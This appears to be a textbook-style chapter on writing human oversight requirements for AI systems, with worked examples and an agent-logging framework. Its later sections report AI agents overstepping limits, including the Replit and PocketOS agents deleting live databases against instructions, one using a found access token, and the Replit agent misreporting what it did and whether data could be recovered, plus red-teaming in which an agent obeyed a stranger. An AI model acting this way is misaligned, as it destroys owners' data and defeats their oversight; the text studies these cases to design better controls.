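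A manufacturer's promise to pay has the same limit. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee family doctors in Germany, who agreed that doctors could not transfer medical responsibility to a language model. One said that this might change if a manufacturer declared its output 99% certain and accepted legal responsibility for it. The patient could then claim compensation from the manufacturer in the 1% of cases where the output was wrong, but the doctor would be no better at recognising those cases.

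Often no one is legally responsible for explaining what an AI system did. Air Canada paid without explaining how its chatbot came to give the wrong answer. In high-risk cases, however, Article 86 of the AI Act lets people significantly affected by a decision ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Once the high-risk rules apply, a rejected applicant could ask the furniture shop for this explanation. The shop would have a legal duty to answer, but it may not know why the software ranked her 40th and would then depend on the vendor. The shop should secure the vendor's help in the purchase contract.

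In *AI and Responsibility* (2025), Kiener describes the general situation as "responsibility abundance", in which many parties are responsible for the harm AI causes and the difficulty is dealing with them all. The Deloitte case fits this description well. The law firm case fits it less easily, because the paralegal has a good excuse and the partners and the vendor may find plausible ones. Even where Kiener is right, the client still has to find out which of the responsible parties will pay, which could have stopped the bad clause and which can explain it. The analyst should record a name for each, because they may be different organisations and only the one that could have stopped the clause can prevent the next one.

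## Writing requirements that close the gap

Suppose the law firm's analyst has confirmed that the paralegal doesn't have the client's instructions on her screen or enough time to check each clause, and that nobody else looks at individual clauses. To close this gap, the firm has to change the software, the workload or the division of duties. The analyst writes oversight requirements, which state how people monitor, approve, correct or stop an AI component, so that whoever makes the change knows exactly what to do.

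### Five moves from a gap to a requirement

Mao and colleagues write the last step of their method as

HOR := f(G)

HOR stands for the human oversight requirements and G for the gaps. The formula means only that the requirements come from the gaps. To get from one to the other, Mao and colleagues use goal-oriented analysis, in five moves:

1. State the main goal that the gap puts at risk.
2. Break it into smaller goals.
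3. Assign each smaller goal to an actor.
4. Look for obstacles, which are conditions under which a goal fails even though an actor has the job of meeting it.
5. Write at least one requirement to remove or reduce each obstacle.

Each requirement includes a link to the obstacle, goal and gap behind it, which engineers call traceability. If the vendor later improves the screen, the firm can look up which duties it introduced only because the old screen was poor.

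### Finding obstacles and resolving them

The search for obstacles comes from *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000). First drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. A journal may plan for every reviewer to return a review within four weeks, for example, but some reviewers will misremember the deadline. Van Lamsweerde and Letier define an obstacle O to a goal G by two conditions, where Dom is what the analyst knows about the setting:

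- {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G: if the obstacle occurs, the goal fails.
- {O, Dom} ⊭ false: the obstacle is consistent with the known facts, so it could occur.

They advise looking for obstacles to goals that already belong to a single actor, because it is easier to see how one person's task can fail than how a whole organisation can. In their checklist, the information an actor needs may be missing, late or wrong, or the actor may forget it, confuse it with something else or draw the wrong conclusion from it. A resource may also be unavailable. For the paralegal, the most obvious missing resource is time. The client's instructions might also arrive after she has approved the clause, or the assistant might link to instructions from an earlier deal.

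Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried this on London's ambulance dispatch software, which failed in October 1992 and again in November. They reconstructed the system's goals from the inquiry report and worked out what could obstruct each one. The obstacles they identified included the problems that had occurred and many that had not. They already knew how the system had failed, so this is weak evidence that analysts would have predicted the failures.

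One obstacle was that a crew might take a different ambulance from the one the software had chosen, making the software's records wrong. The table shows four ways to resolve an obstacle. All its ambulance examples concern this swap, except the one about breakdowns.

| Resolution | Ambulance service | Law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the obstacle | Stop ambulances from leaving the station without an order | Block approval of a revision until the client's instruction is on the screen |
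| Reassign the goal | Let crews choose which ambulance to send | Give liability clauses to the lawyer who took the client's instructions |
| Weaken the goal | Expect an ambulance to arrive only if it doesn't break down | Ask the paralegal to compare revisions with the instructions, not to certify that they are legally sound |
| Reduce the damage | Have the crew report the swap so that the radio operator can correct the records | Tell the client about a bad clause quickly, while the other side may still agree to change it |

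Weakening a goal leaves part of the original goal with no one responsible for it, even though it is an easy change to make. If an ambulance breakdown no longer counts as a failure, someone still has to make sure a working ambulance arrives. Likewise, if the paralegal no longer certifies that revisions are legally sound, the firm has to give that job to someone else.

A resolution can also introduce a new obstacle. The ambulance service could remove the address from the printed order and show it only on a terminal inside the chosen ambulance. This would stop crews from swapping vehicles, but van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that it would be risky if the terminals often broke down. The analyst therefore has to search for obstacles again after each change.

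Some obstacles are too minor to resolve. In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde estimates how likely each one is and how much it matters. In his example, an ambulance should arrive within 14 minutes in at least 95% of cases. Crews are outside their familiar area 20% of the time, their satellite navigation fails 10% of the time, and when both happen they get lost 95% of the time. The chance of getting lost is therefore

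0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 1.9%

After adding traffic jams, breakdowns and faults elsewhere in the process, he expects ambulances to arrive on time in only 92.8% of cases. No single obstacle would bring the figure below 95%, but some pairs would. A law firm will rarely have such precise estimates, but it can still set a minimum success rate for a duty and measure whether people meet it.

### The published requirements for the contract assistant

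Mao and colleagues apply the five moves to the law firm. The main goal is that people review and approve AI revisions using transparent and traceable evidence. They divide it into two smaller goals, one for the paralegal and one for the assistant.

| | Paralegal | Contract assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller goal | Confirm that each revision is accurate, relevant and legally sound before approving it | Give explanations, confidence indicators and source links for each clause |
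| Obstacle | She may not see enough of the reasoning to validate a revision confidently | It may have no way to track evidence or explain its output |
| Requirement on the software | Display source references, confidence indicators and short summaries of the reasoning (R1s) | Keep detailed logs of reasoning steps and evidence sources (R2s) |
| Requirement on a person | The paralegal verifies that each change has adequate evidence and justification before approving it (R1h) | The senior lawyer periodically audits the logs (R2h) |

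This derivation's best feature is that it pairs duties for people with requirements for the software. If a firm wrote only R1h, it would be telling the paralegal to check evidence that the assistant doesn't show her. R1s requires the assistant to show that evidence, so she can check it and the vendor knows what to build.

### Problems with the four requirements

Mao and colleagues found an accountability gap for the paralegal and an ownership gap for the senior lawyer. They label the assistant's goal with the senior lawyer's role but assign it to the assistant, so the senior lawyer has no goal. The senior lawyer appears only in R2h, to audit logs, perhaps weeks after the client has signed. An audit may reveal poor explanations, but the four requirements close only part of the ownership gap because none of them makes anyone answer to the client for the finished contract.

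R1h also largely repeats the paralegal's goal. The obstacle was that she couldn't validate the revisions, and telling her to do so doesn't remove it. She depends on R1s, which treats sources and summaries of reasoning as equally helpful, although sources worked better for catching errors in the experiment with factual questions. None of the requirements gives her more time.

A requirement for "adequate evidence" cannot be checked. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* lists "adequate" as an unverifiable term, along with "sufficient" and "appropriate". One auditor might accept a link to a statute, while another might expect a recent judgment on the same wording. "Periodically" is also too vague, because an audit every ten years would comply.

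All four requirements concern revisions that the assistant suggests. If the assistant overlooks a dangerous clause in the original contract, everyone can meet all four requirements and the client can still lose money.

The logs may not help much either. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy a legal duty to keep records and still lack the facts needed for oversight. After a loss, the firm would want to know whether the paralegal had the client's instructions in front of her when she approved the clause, which even a complete log of the model's reasoning would not show.

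Mao and colleagues acknowledge that organisations can shift liability for AI errors onto reviewers even when the documentation is transparent. R1h could make this easier because the firm could accuse the paralegal of approving a clause without adequate evidence, and she would have no agreed standard to cite in her defence.

### Requirements that someone can check

A checkable oversight requirement must specify who decides, what they must see, how long they have, what they may stop, what record they leave, who takes over from them, and what would show that the oversight is failing. The next table gives these details for the law firm. The numbers are illustrative, and a real firm would have to find its own by timing people at work.

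| | Paralegal | Senior lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Accepts, rejects or refers each revision | Decides every revision that the paralegal refers |
| What they see | The original clause, the revision, the client's instruction and the legal source on one screen | The same, with the paralegal's reason for referring it |
| Time | 10 minutes per revision, so at most 40 a day | 30 minutes per revision, so at most 4 a day |
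| What they may stop | The contract | The contract, and the firm's use of the assistant |
| Record | The decision, the time, and the version of each document on the screen | The decision and the reason for it |
| Who takes over | A named second paralegal | A named partner |
| Sign of failure | Misses more than one planted error in ten | Leaves a referred revision undecided for more than a working day |

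The analyst then turns the table into separate sentences. NASA recommends one thought per requirement, in a form that names the responsible party and what that party "shall" do. It also advises keeping duties for people apart from requirements on the product, which helps here because the vendor and the firm need different lists. Part of the result might read:

- The assistant shall display the client's written instruction beside each revision.
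- The assistant shall keep the contract locked while any revision awaits a decision.
- The paralegal shall read the original liability, payment and termination clauses before opening the assistant's suggestions.
- The paralegal's manager shall assign each paralegal at most 40 revisions per working day.
- The senior lawyer shall notify the client within two working days of learning that a signed contract contains a harmful clause.

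Reading the original clauses first gives the paralegal a chance to notice what the assistant overlooked and helps her judge independently. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that when people read a machine's verdict before forming their own view, their errors are no longer independent of the machine's. The limit on assignments gives a duty to the manager, who has none in the published requirements. The duty to notify the client gives the senior lawyer part of the missing ownership.

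The requirements should also specify which documents the reviewer must open. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model reviewed drafts that sometimes contained one wrong figure. When it could look up only one line of the source accounts, it caught a third of the errors, and with nine look-ups it caught them all. When the number of look-ups was left up to the model, it nearly always checked either everything or nothing. People may behave differently, but an instruction to "check the sources" would also leave a paralegal to decide how much to check.

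Some of these requirements are easy to verify. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) pairs oversight requirements with checks, such as confirming that an operator can take control of the system at any time. The firm can similarly test the lock by trying to release a contract with an undecided revision.

Testing whether the paralegal catches errors takes longer. Suppose the firm wants good evidence that she catches at least 90% of planted errors. A reviewer who catches exactly 90% has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 in a row, so if the paralegal catches all 29, the firm can be fairly confident that her rate is above 90%. If she misses any, the firm needs a larger test.

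Ghanem also suggests comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often it is wrong. If the assistant gets 2% of revisions wrong and the paralegal rejects only 0.2%, she is catching at most a tenth of the errors. A rejection rate of 2% would be less informative, since she might be rejecting good revisions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people discover each defect during review, afterwards, or once the product is in use. For the law firm, the worst category would be errors found after the client signed.

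Requirements also need a measure of delay. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about people reviewing AI agents' work, divides the delay into the time until a monitor flags a problem, the time from the flag until a person reviews it, and the time from the review until someone fixes it. A firm that measured only the total might hire more reviewers when most of the delay came from waiting for the vendor to correct the software.

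*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions that make an overseer effective, which the analyst can use as a last check. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which fatigue can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly. The rewritten requirements provide for the first three. The paralegal could still lack motivation if her manager judges her by how many contracts she clears, so the firm would have to change that measure as well.

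### Choosing what to change

At ten minutes per revision, a contract with 200 revisions takes the paralegal five days instead of one. The partners may reasonably ask whether there is a faster way to close the gap.

| Change | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Give the person more information | A document would expose the error, and the person has time to read it | More material to read in the same time |
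| Give the person more power | The person recognises errors but cannot stop them | The person pays a price for using the power |
| Give the person less work | The person catches errors when not rushed | Higher costs and longer waits |
| Move the duty to someone else | Another person has the missing knowledge or control | The new holder becomes overloaded |
| Do not automate the step | Errors are serious, hard to reverse and hard to detect | The firm loses the benefit of the software |

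The paralegal needs both information and time. More power would do little, because the paralegal can already reject any clause, whereas the insurance company's auditor could see errors but not stop them.

The firm can save time by checking some revisions less closely than others. Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow: how serious the consequences are, whether people can reverse them, how quickly someone must act, how easily someone can verify the result, and whether an adversary might interfere. Correcting clause numbering is low-risk and easy to check. A liability cap can cost the client a large sum, and the firm cannot withdraw it alone once both sides have signed. If only 40 of the 200 revisions affect liability, payment or termination, the paralegal can check those properly in one day. The partners would have to accept a lighter check on the other 160 and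 put their names to that decision. They could also stop the assistant from rewriting liability clauses and have a lawyer draft them.

The senior lawyer can take over the duty only if the paralegal refers no more than four of her 40 revisions a day, because that is all the lawyer has time to review. If two people share the duty, responsibility can become diffuse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) found this risk in a hiring system with two designated overseers. They were applying their template from *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which documents who oversees a system, what they monitor and when they intervene.

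The firm might also consider using a second AI model as a checker, but it may miss the same errors that the assistant makes. Ghanem measures this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the assistant's errors by its miss rate on errors that someone planted independently. If the checker misses 30% of the assistant's errors but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and a test with only planted errors would make the checker look much better than it is. Buying the checker from another vendor may not solve this, because both models may have learned from similar data.

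### Starting from a scenario or a shared rule

Mao and colleagues say that analysts can also derive requirements from scenarios or aspects, though they work through only the goal-oriented version. In the scenario-based approach, the analyst describes the interactions between people and software that would prevent the gap. For example, the paralegal refers a clause at five o'clock on a Friday, after the senior lawyer has left, and the client wants to sign that evening. Working through this scenario quickly reveals that nobody has named a deputy. Staff can discuss scenarios easily, but the approach covers only the situations that someone thinks of.

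An aspect is a concern that affects many parts of a system. If the firm also uses AI for emails and legal research, it could write one rule that every AI-written document must carry the model version and the name of the person who approved it. This would keep the firm's records consistent, but it would not reveal that a particular reviewer has too little time. A firm could use goals to divide duties, scenarios to test difficult situations, and aspects to set rules that apply everywhere.

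### Approval without time or power

The easiest requirement to write is that a person must approve every output, but it may do nothing more than put a human in the process. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna used a system that let them reject claims without opening the patient's file. Over two months they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

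Two Cigna members sued the company. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable" and, according to The Hospitalist, said it uses the technology to verify the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. Low-cost claims may well need less attention than a liability clause, but even an experienced doctor cannot know whether a patient's case is an exception without opening the file.

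*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) requires an overseer to be prepared and in a position to intervene, so merely rubber-stamping outputs would not count as meaningful oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can encourage rubber-stamping by rewarding people for accepting outputs quickly.

An analyst can catch the worst cases before launch by multiplying the expected number of outputs by the time a proper check takes, then comparing the result with the hours the reviewers have. Ghanem concludes that an action does not belong in an approval queue if reviewers have too little time to check it properly. The organisation then has to slow the software down, restrict it to actions that are safe without review, or give the step back to a person.

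## Applying the analysis to AI agents that take many steps

An approval queue works only if the software waits for an answer. The law firm's contract assistant waits, but an AI agent may not. Suppose the furniture shop replaces its email assistant with an agent that can handle a return from start to finish. An adviser types "sort out this customer's return", and the agent looks up the order, changes the stock record, emails the customer, pays the refund and deletes the old delivery booking.

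The adviser made one decision, but the agent might take 50 steps to carry it out. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. About two returns in five would then contain a mistake, and the adviser might not find out until the money had left the shop's account. The agent may also pass work to a courier company's agent that the adviser has never heard of, and it may have permissions that the adviser doesn't know about.

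### One class of action at a time

When an agent can both look up orders and pay out money, the analyst lists the kinds of action it can take and rates control and transparency separately for each.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a scale that helps with the control rating. At the lower end, the software only recommends an action. In the middle, it takes reversible actions that a person approves, and at the upper end, it changes things directly. The shop might decide on these settings.

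| Action | Control | Transparency | Who may grant the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order or an email | Low: nobody approves each look-up | High: a log lists every record opened | Customer data manager |
| Write to the stock record | High afterwards: staff can restore the old value | High: the record shows both values | Warehouse manager |
| Send an email to a customer | High: an adviser approves each one | High: the adviser sees the email, the order and the policy | Team lead |
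| Pay a refund | High above £50, low below it | High: the order and the amount appear together | Finance manager |
| Delete a customer's account | The agent may only recommend it | High: a person sees what the deletion would remove | Nobody |

The analyst then pairs each row with the people involved and tests the duties as before. For instance, an adviser may have time to check every refund above £50 but not every stock change.

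Permissions also need checking in combination. An agent that can both read customers' emails and send emails can send one customer's private details to another, even though each permission looks manageable on its own.

Zhu and Cai distinguish the person who delegates a task, the person who operates the agent and the people it affects. In the shop, these are the manager, the adviser and the customer. The customer never agreed to the use of the agent, so the shop has to give customers a way to complain and get mistakes corrected.

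### Granting permissions and checking them again

Whoever grants a permission should be responsible for everything it allows, so they must be able to find out what that is. The finance manager can take responsibility for "refunds of up to £50 on orders from the last 30 days, until the end of March", but not for "access to the payment system" unless she knows everything that system allows. If the agent passes work to a second agent, the second should receive only the permissions it needs for that work.

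*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing these limits in a specification that lists the agents, tools, data sources and points where a person must decide. Separate software enforces the limits, so they do not depend on the agent following its instructions. The specification also restricts changes to the system while it runs, such as adding another agent. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype of selected parts, which shows that those parts can work but not how many accidents they would prevent.

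A written specification also helps the shop notice when it needs to repeat the analysis. A new model may make different mistakes, so the shop should repeat its tests with planted errors. A new tool adds a row to the table, and may bring new legal duties if staff use the agent for something like recruitment. The shop should also review the analysis when the agent's standing instructions or permissions change. Someone must be told about these changes, because the people using an agent may not know which model it runs on.

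### How developers oversee agents

Software developers were among the first to use agents heavily at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and found four kinds of oversight.

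| Kind of oversight | What developers did |
|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions, or listed things the agent must never delete |
| Planning together | Agreed a plan with the agent and divided the work into small tasks |
| Monitoring during the work | Rarely did it, and mostly glanced at the agent's reasoning when they did |
| Review afterwards | Read the changed code, ran tests and asked for corrections |

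The developers put varying effort into controlling their agents in advance. One kept a list of forbidden deletions, while another used the default settings and had barely looked at the alternatives. A third worked with an agent that another team had installed, and did not think the developers using it had chosen its model.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers skipped monitoring because they gave agents small tasks. One developer said that a task usually took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. It is reasonable to wait that long and then look at the result, but doing so is much riskier with longer tasks. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a run of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that lasted 25 hours.

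Reviewing the agent's work afterwards was the most common topic in the interviews, and developers shortened it in four ways. They treated the agreed plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed. They also trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. For example, one developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

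Some developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would rely on him to know what the code did. But even a careful reviewer has to start the review again after each correction, since the agent may have changed something else.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and interviews record only what people say they do, so the study cannot establish how common these habits are. It still gives an analyst good reason to doubt a requirement that "the developer monitors the agent", because most of these experienced people at well-resourced companies did not monitor the agent. Limits that take effect before the agent starts are a safer basis for oversight.

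### An agent that asked the wrong person

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when strangers can talk to an agent. They set up six agents with email accounts, chat, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

In the first case study, a researcher called Natalie asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash belonged to someone else, Chris. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, then approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash wiped its email setup and reported that the secret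 was gone. Chris had to reinstall the setup and could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website.

Ash asked for confirmation before a destructive action, so it would have met a requirement that "the agent shall ask for confirmation before deleting anything." But the person who confirmed had no authority to do so. An oversight requirement for an agent therefore has to name who may confirm, and the software has to check that the confirmation comes from that person.

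Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault and list five candidates: Natalie, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the agent software, and the company that trained the model. They leave the question open, but the realizability test narrows it. The agent cannot meet a duty to obey only its owner, because a language model receives the owner's words and a stranger's words as the same kind of text and so cannot reliably tell who has authority. The people who install the agent can meet this duty by having separate software check the sender's account before any destructive command runs.

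In the experiment, the research team had deliberately given the agents unrestricted access, so somebody was answerable. On a personal computer, OpenClaw, the software that ran these agents, can by default reach all the owner's files and passwords. An ordinary owner who accepted these defaults without understanding them might have a fair excuse, and the analyst would then have to ask what OpenClaw's developers had told users.

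Other cases show why permissions need to be checked in combination and across agents. One agent refused to reveal a social security number but forwarded the whole email, which contained the number along with bank and medical details. Another stored a link to rules that an outsider could edit, and shared the link with a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had caused harm, an investigator would have had to trace the harm back through both agents to a person neither agent's owner had authorised.

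The agents also resisted some attacks, such as requests to forge an email's sender. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, so their cases show that such failures can happen but not how often.

### The Replit deletion from start to finish

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing an AI agent on Replit, a platform for building software. He had declared a code freeze, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them, and he accused it of fabricating reports and user data to cover up the deletion.

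The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. He recovered the data himself. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. But it also described the rollback as affecting the "development environment", so a user might reasonably have doubted whether it covered live data.

The table reconstructs the main responsibilities from these public accounts.

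| Responsibility | Who held it in practice | Who could carry it out | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent's development work away from live data | Nobody | Replit | Unassigned |
| Enforce the freeze | The agent, through a written instruction | Replit | Misassigned |
| Approve each change first | Lemkin | Lemkin, if the software waited for him | He could not stop a change he had not seen |
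| Say whether the data could be recovered | The agent | Replit | Misassigned |
| Decide whether to use live data in the trial | Lemkin | Lemkin | None |

For ordinary code changes, Lemkin could give instructions and inspect the results. He had little control over the deletion and found out only afterwards, so in Mao and colleagues' terms it was autonomous generation. He was both the operator and the approver. For this case, their table suggests a disempowerment gap, which fits Lemkin well because he had to approve changes he never saw. However, the table doesn't account for Replit.

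The duty to keep the live data unchanged fails the realizability test for Lemkin, because he controlled only the wording of his instructions. It fails for the agent too, because a written prohibition makes a model less likely to do something but does not prevent it. Replit could meet the duty by denying the agent access to the live database.

A decision tree shows that both Replit and Lemkin could have prevented the loss. Replit could have blocked access, and Lemkin could have kept live data out of the trial. It is fair to expect more of Replit, because Lemkin had given a clear order and could not see that nothing enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. So the incident exposed unassigned and misassigned duties, but not a responsibility gap.

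The agent's own account added little. It wrote that it had "panicked" and made a "catastrophic failure of judgment". This fluent confession is no better evidence than any other text the model generates, and the model had just been wrong about the rollback.

These requirements would have closed the holes:

- Replit shall give an agent doing development work no access to the live database.
- During a freeze, the database shall reject every change the agent attempts.
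- The platform shall hold each deletion until the account owner approves it on a screen showing the database's name and the number of records.
- The platform shall list the available restore points on a page that the agent cannot alter.
- The account owner shall restore a backup to a test copy before giving an agent access to live data.

Masad announced automatic separation of development and live databases, which matches the first requirement. He also announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The planning mode would help during a freeze if the user remembered to switch it on.

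### A second deletion, with more companies involved

Separating the two environments did not protect PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when its login details failed. According to Botcrawl, it searched the company's code and found an access token in an unrelated file. The token, a kind of password for PocketOS's data host, Railway, gave more access than PocketOS had expected. The agent used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database.

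| | Replit, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction the agent broke | Change nothing without approval | Run no destructive command unless asked |
| How it reached live data | Its development work had access | It found a token in a file |
| Backups | Survived, although the agent wrote that rollback would fail | On the same volume, so the deletion removed them |
| Who recovered the data | Lemkin | Railway |

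*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports the instruction against destructive commands. In both incidents, a sentence in the agent's instructions was used in place of a technical control.

The PocketOS incident is a harder case because it involved four companies. PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway let a single command wipe the data and the backups without confirmation. Cursor supplied the agent and Anthropic the model. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's behaviour.

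The tests support him. PocketOS could have prevented the loss by storing the token elsewhere, and Railway could have done so by delaying deletions, without either company predicting what the model would do. If PocketOS could not see how much access the token gave, it has a partial excuse, and Railway is answerable for explaining that access. An analyst would record this as a dependency between the two companies, and would search every file the agent can read for passwords before letting it start.

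Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway later restored the data and extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before a deletion becomes final. The deletion took nine seconds, so no reviewer could have stopped it once it began, but a 48-hour delay gives a person time to notice.

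The problem is spreading beyond software companies. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, an agent reportedly deleted a finished season of the Swedish television programme The Challenge, and the producers postponed its premiere.

### What the log has to show

After an incident like these, a company needs to establish who authorised what. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports a survey of 300 business leaders by the security company Arkose Labs, in which only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Arkose has an interest in such worries, but it is still worth asking before launch whether the company could prove this. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* (Goli, 2026) also separates knowing what an agent may do from proving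 what it did.

| Question | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| Who asked for the action? | The exact request and a verified account, since anyone can copy a display name |
| Who gave the agent the power to do it? | The permission used, who granted it, what it covers and when it expires |
| What did the approver approve? | The exact action and what the screen showed |
| What happened? | The result recorded by the database, bank or email server |
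| Did another agent pass the work on? | Every handover, linked to the one before |
| What was the agent running on? | The model version, tools and standing instructions at that moment |

At PocketOS, a log of Railway's commands could show that the token was valid. That would prove the system allowed the deletion, but not that any person had authorised it for this task. The second row of the table separates these two facts.

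The fourth row excludes the agent's own reports because Ash reported deleting a secret that was still in the mailbox. The log also has to be stored where the agent cannot change it, because the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study could edit any file in their workspaces, including their memories and instructions.

#### Signed messages and a graded verdict

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, argue that ordinary logs fail once money is at stake. Engineers keep them for finding faults, so they may not prove who wrote an entry, in what order the entries came or whether any are missing. Du and Chen propose a system, also called Audita, in which every message between agents has five parts:

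m = (a, π, C, φ, σ)

Here a is the author, π the content, C the earlier messages it responds to, φ the effect the author commits to producing, and σ a digital signature. At regular intervals the system computes a cryptographic code from the messages, which changes if anyone alters them. The vendor, the operator, the insurer and the regulator each hold the code, so none of them can change the record without the others being able to detect it.

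After an incident, Audita first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then scores the rest by how much would have had to be different to avoid the harm:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is a smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, and W is the set of other messages the calculation must hold fixed. Suppose a planning agent at the shop tells two other agents to free up storage, and each of them sends a command that would delete the customer database. Removing only one command would not have saved the data, so X contains both and each sender scores ½. Removing the planner's instruction would have stopped both commands, so the planner scores 1. The scores add up to 2 because each measures how much a party mattered rather than its share of the blame.

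The verdict covers four elements of negligence law: what duty each party had, whether the party broke it, whether the breach changed the result, and how much harm followed. A party can therefore have broken a duty or caused harm without having done both.

In tests on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, Audita's scores had an average error of 0.159, against 0.589 for a language model that identified a culprit from the log. In 300 simulated accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita never assigned blame, while the language models always did. Forging entries in an unsigned copy of the record shifted blame to an innocent party in all 450 attempts, but had no effect on the signed version.

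Audita confirms its findings by running the events again with one message removed. This gives exact results only if the company can reproduce the model's behaviour, which it usually cannot do with a vendor-hosted model. On existing logs of events that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita did no better than the language models. Audita also misses anything that happens outside the recorded channel, such as a manager telling an adviser in the corridor to approve everything. The evidence comes from simulations, not from working factories or offices.

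### When the record is complete and nobody answers

Even a perfect log may describe a responsibility gap precisely without closing it. Audita's verdicts cover software agents as well as people, so a verdict could be that the planning agent broke its duty and that the breach destroyed the database. The shop's customers would still have nobody to claim from. If every party kept to its duties and the data was lost anyway, the verdict would be that nobody was culpable.

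The verdict also depends on who wrote the duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts of their test cases the same and changed only the list of duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of the cases. If a shop gave its advisers the duty to "ensure that all agent actions are correct", a signed and sealed record would show an adviser in breach after every accident. The adviser would then be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

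Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, makes a related objection about an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Singh argues that describing the agents as "going rogue", as many people did, hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible, including how much freedom the agents had. Even a complete log of the agents' commands could leave out the decision to give them that freedom.

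The objection is right about what logs can do, but it doesn't justify keeping poor ones. Du and Chen offer their verdict as evidence for people and courts to weigh, and without a record Lemkin or Crane could argue with a supplier for months about which command ran. For every software agent, the record should name a person or company that accepted responsibility for it before it received its permissions. The log should include that acceptance and the decisions about how much freedom to allow the agent. In the shop, the agent could not pay a refund until the finance manager had put her name to the £50 limit, and a customer complaining about a refund would know that someone at the shop had to answer the complaint.

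## How well the method has been shown to work

An analysis like the furniture shop's takes hours of staff time, so the shop's managers might reasonably ask whether it finds gaps that a competent analyst would otherwise miss. Mao and colleagues have tested their method in one user study, which provides some evidence that it produces tidier documents but almost none that it finds more gaps.

### What the participants did

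The 24 unpaid participants were 17 computer science students, three software engineers, two quantitative analysts and two early-career researchers. They came from Hong Kong, mainland China, Japan and Australia. Fifteen had at most two years' experience of software or requirements engineering, and 11 rated their familiarity with goal-oriented analysis at 1 or 2 out of 5.

Each participant worked alone through an online form and wrote requirements for two fictional hospital systems: a physician's treatment assistant and software that sends follow-up messages. For one system, participants used plain goal-oriented analysis, with its five moves. For the other, they used the new method, describing and pairing the system and the people before making the same five moves. Mao and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to use the new method on the treatment assistant and the other half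 to use it on the messaging software.

Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the new method was better, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two experts who had not taken part scored the documents without being told which method had produced each one.

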